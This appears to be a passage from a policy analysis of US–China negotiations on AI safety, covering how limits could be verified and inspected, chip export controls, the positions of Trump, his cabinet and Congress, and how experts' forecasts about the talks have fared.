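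A government that feared only hackers and terrorists would have little reason to accept such limits. It would want better safeguards and probably better AI of its own. It might still agree to limits if it feared that a rival was about to pull far ahead, but that motive would disappear once it caught up. Limits would last longest if both governments thought that nobody could safely build the forbidden system.

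Inspection would be easier for some kinds of work than for others. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres and foreign inspectors visit ten each year, chosen at random. If the country spreads a forbidden training run across 20 of them, the inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one. If it hides the work in a single centre, the chance falls to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the chances of detection would be lower if inspectors didn't always recognize the forbidden work when they saw it. They may not recognize research on self-improvement, which could consist of AI agents writing code and running small experiments alongside a company's ordinary work.

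Inspectors would also have to look outside China and the United States. Washington tightened its chip rules in November because Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in third countries. A count of the chips in China would have missed these.

The Los Angeles Times reported in September that top American officials doubt anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement with China on AI. Henry Gao's comments on data sovereignty suggest that Beijing would also object to foreigners inspecting its data centres. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and he thought it more realistic to discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

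Lewis's objection is very strong against verified limits but weaker against alerts and tests, which can help the two governments find out whether they see the risks in the same way. The United States could agree to share warnings without being sure what Xi means by loss of control, but an American president would need to know much more before stopping work at American laboratories in the expectation that China would do the same.

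China's rejection of a slowdown is a further obstacle, though Beijing was replying to proposals that would have preserved an American lead. That lead may be shrinking. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 9 percent in May. Other evaluations suggest a wider gap. If the gap is that small, Beijing has less reason to object that a pause would lock in American superiority, but catching up this quickly also makes it less likely to want one.

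### Trump, his cabinet and the new Congress

In his post ruling out new limits on AI before the September summit, Trump also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), the Los Angeles Times reports. In November he began to talk of "joint guardrails" with Xi, but he still objected to international rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. His position leaves room for alerts and exchanges on testing, which restrict nobody, but not for verified limits, and he has two more years in office.

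Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is the best hope for the talks but also a source of Chinese distrust. He has argued within the administration for modest, voluntary guardrails. Less than two weeks before the first round of talks, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. The November chip rule came from the Commerce Department, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

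Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, KJZZ reports. The cabinet member running the safety talks is tougher on chips than Lutnick, so Beijing cannot easily find one American ally on both safety and chips.

The new export rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied". Disagreement over chips had derailed the Geneva talks in 2024, but this time Xi still proposed closer coordination on human control of AI, which suggests that Beijing can now separate the two issues when it wants to.

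China has not entirely stopped linking AI dialogue to export controls. A week before the summit, a China Daily editorial said that dialogue and cooperation on AI would help manage risks, but it accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. If China does retaliate over chips, the AI dialogue would be easy to postpone, because the same people lead it and the trade talks, and both follow the same schedule.

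Congress could complicate negotiations after its new members take office in January. Democrats are signalling a push for stricter controls on advanced chips, William Yang of the International Crisis Group said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Some Democrats also want much stronger AI safety rules. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. Democrats could therefore make Beijing angrier about chips while giving American negotiators more to offer on limits on AI. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects hearings and investigations to create uncertainty, though she told VOA that Trump's preferences and White House decisions would remain influential.

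### How the forecasts have turned out

Aalok Mehta of CSIS made the most accurate prediction. On the day of the September summit, he called a hotline and a promise of further dialogue the "most likely scenario", and the governments announced both within two days. He also expected some discussion of distillation, which neither government's published account mentions. His warning that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it still applies.

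The week before the summit, his CSIS colleague Scott Kennedy said it was "entirely unlikely" that the two sides would hold the AI meeting they were supposed to hold beforehand. The Commerce Ministry's statement in Global Times confirmed that they did hold it. Kennedy was more accurate in fearing that the result might be "few if any guardrails", as neither government has since announced a joint rule for AI developers.

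He added that this outcome "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine". That is harder to judge. Xi has kept asking for human control, and Trump now says he wants guardrails too, but neither has published a proposal that would oblige his own country's companies to do anything.

The forecast in the title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) has also held up. The rest of the title is a caution against counting the two men out, which would have been consistent with almost any result.

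The Brookings speakers were more hopeful about November. Sheehan said that meaningful results would include a "structured ongoing dialogue" and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. China Daily reports that Chan hoped for both and considered them feasible. According to 聯合新聞網, the two sides then confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round and prepared for it within the trade consultations. There was no word of a meeting by the following day, so it was too early to say whether the two speakers would get the dialogue they wanted, and they were still waiting for the incident channel.

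Sheehan had also suggested that the best near-term outcome might be "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. That describes mid-November quite well, when Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week that the two presidents talked about keeping AI under human control.

Leahy was giving advice more than making a forecast. He wanted superintelligence on the agenda as a core national security threat. The Trump administration has put "superintelligence" in its title for the talks, but neither government has proposed the mutual monitoring that Leahy had in mind.
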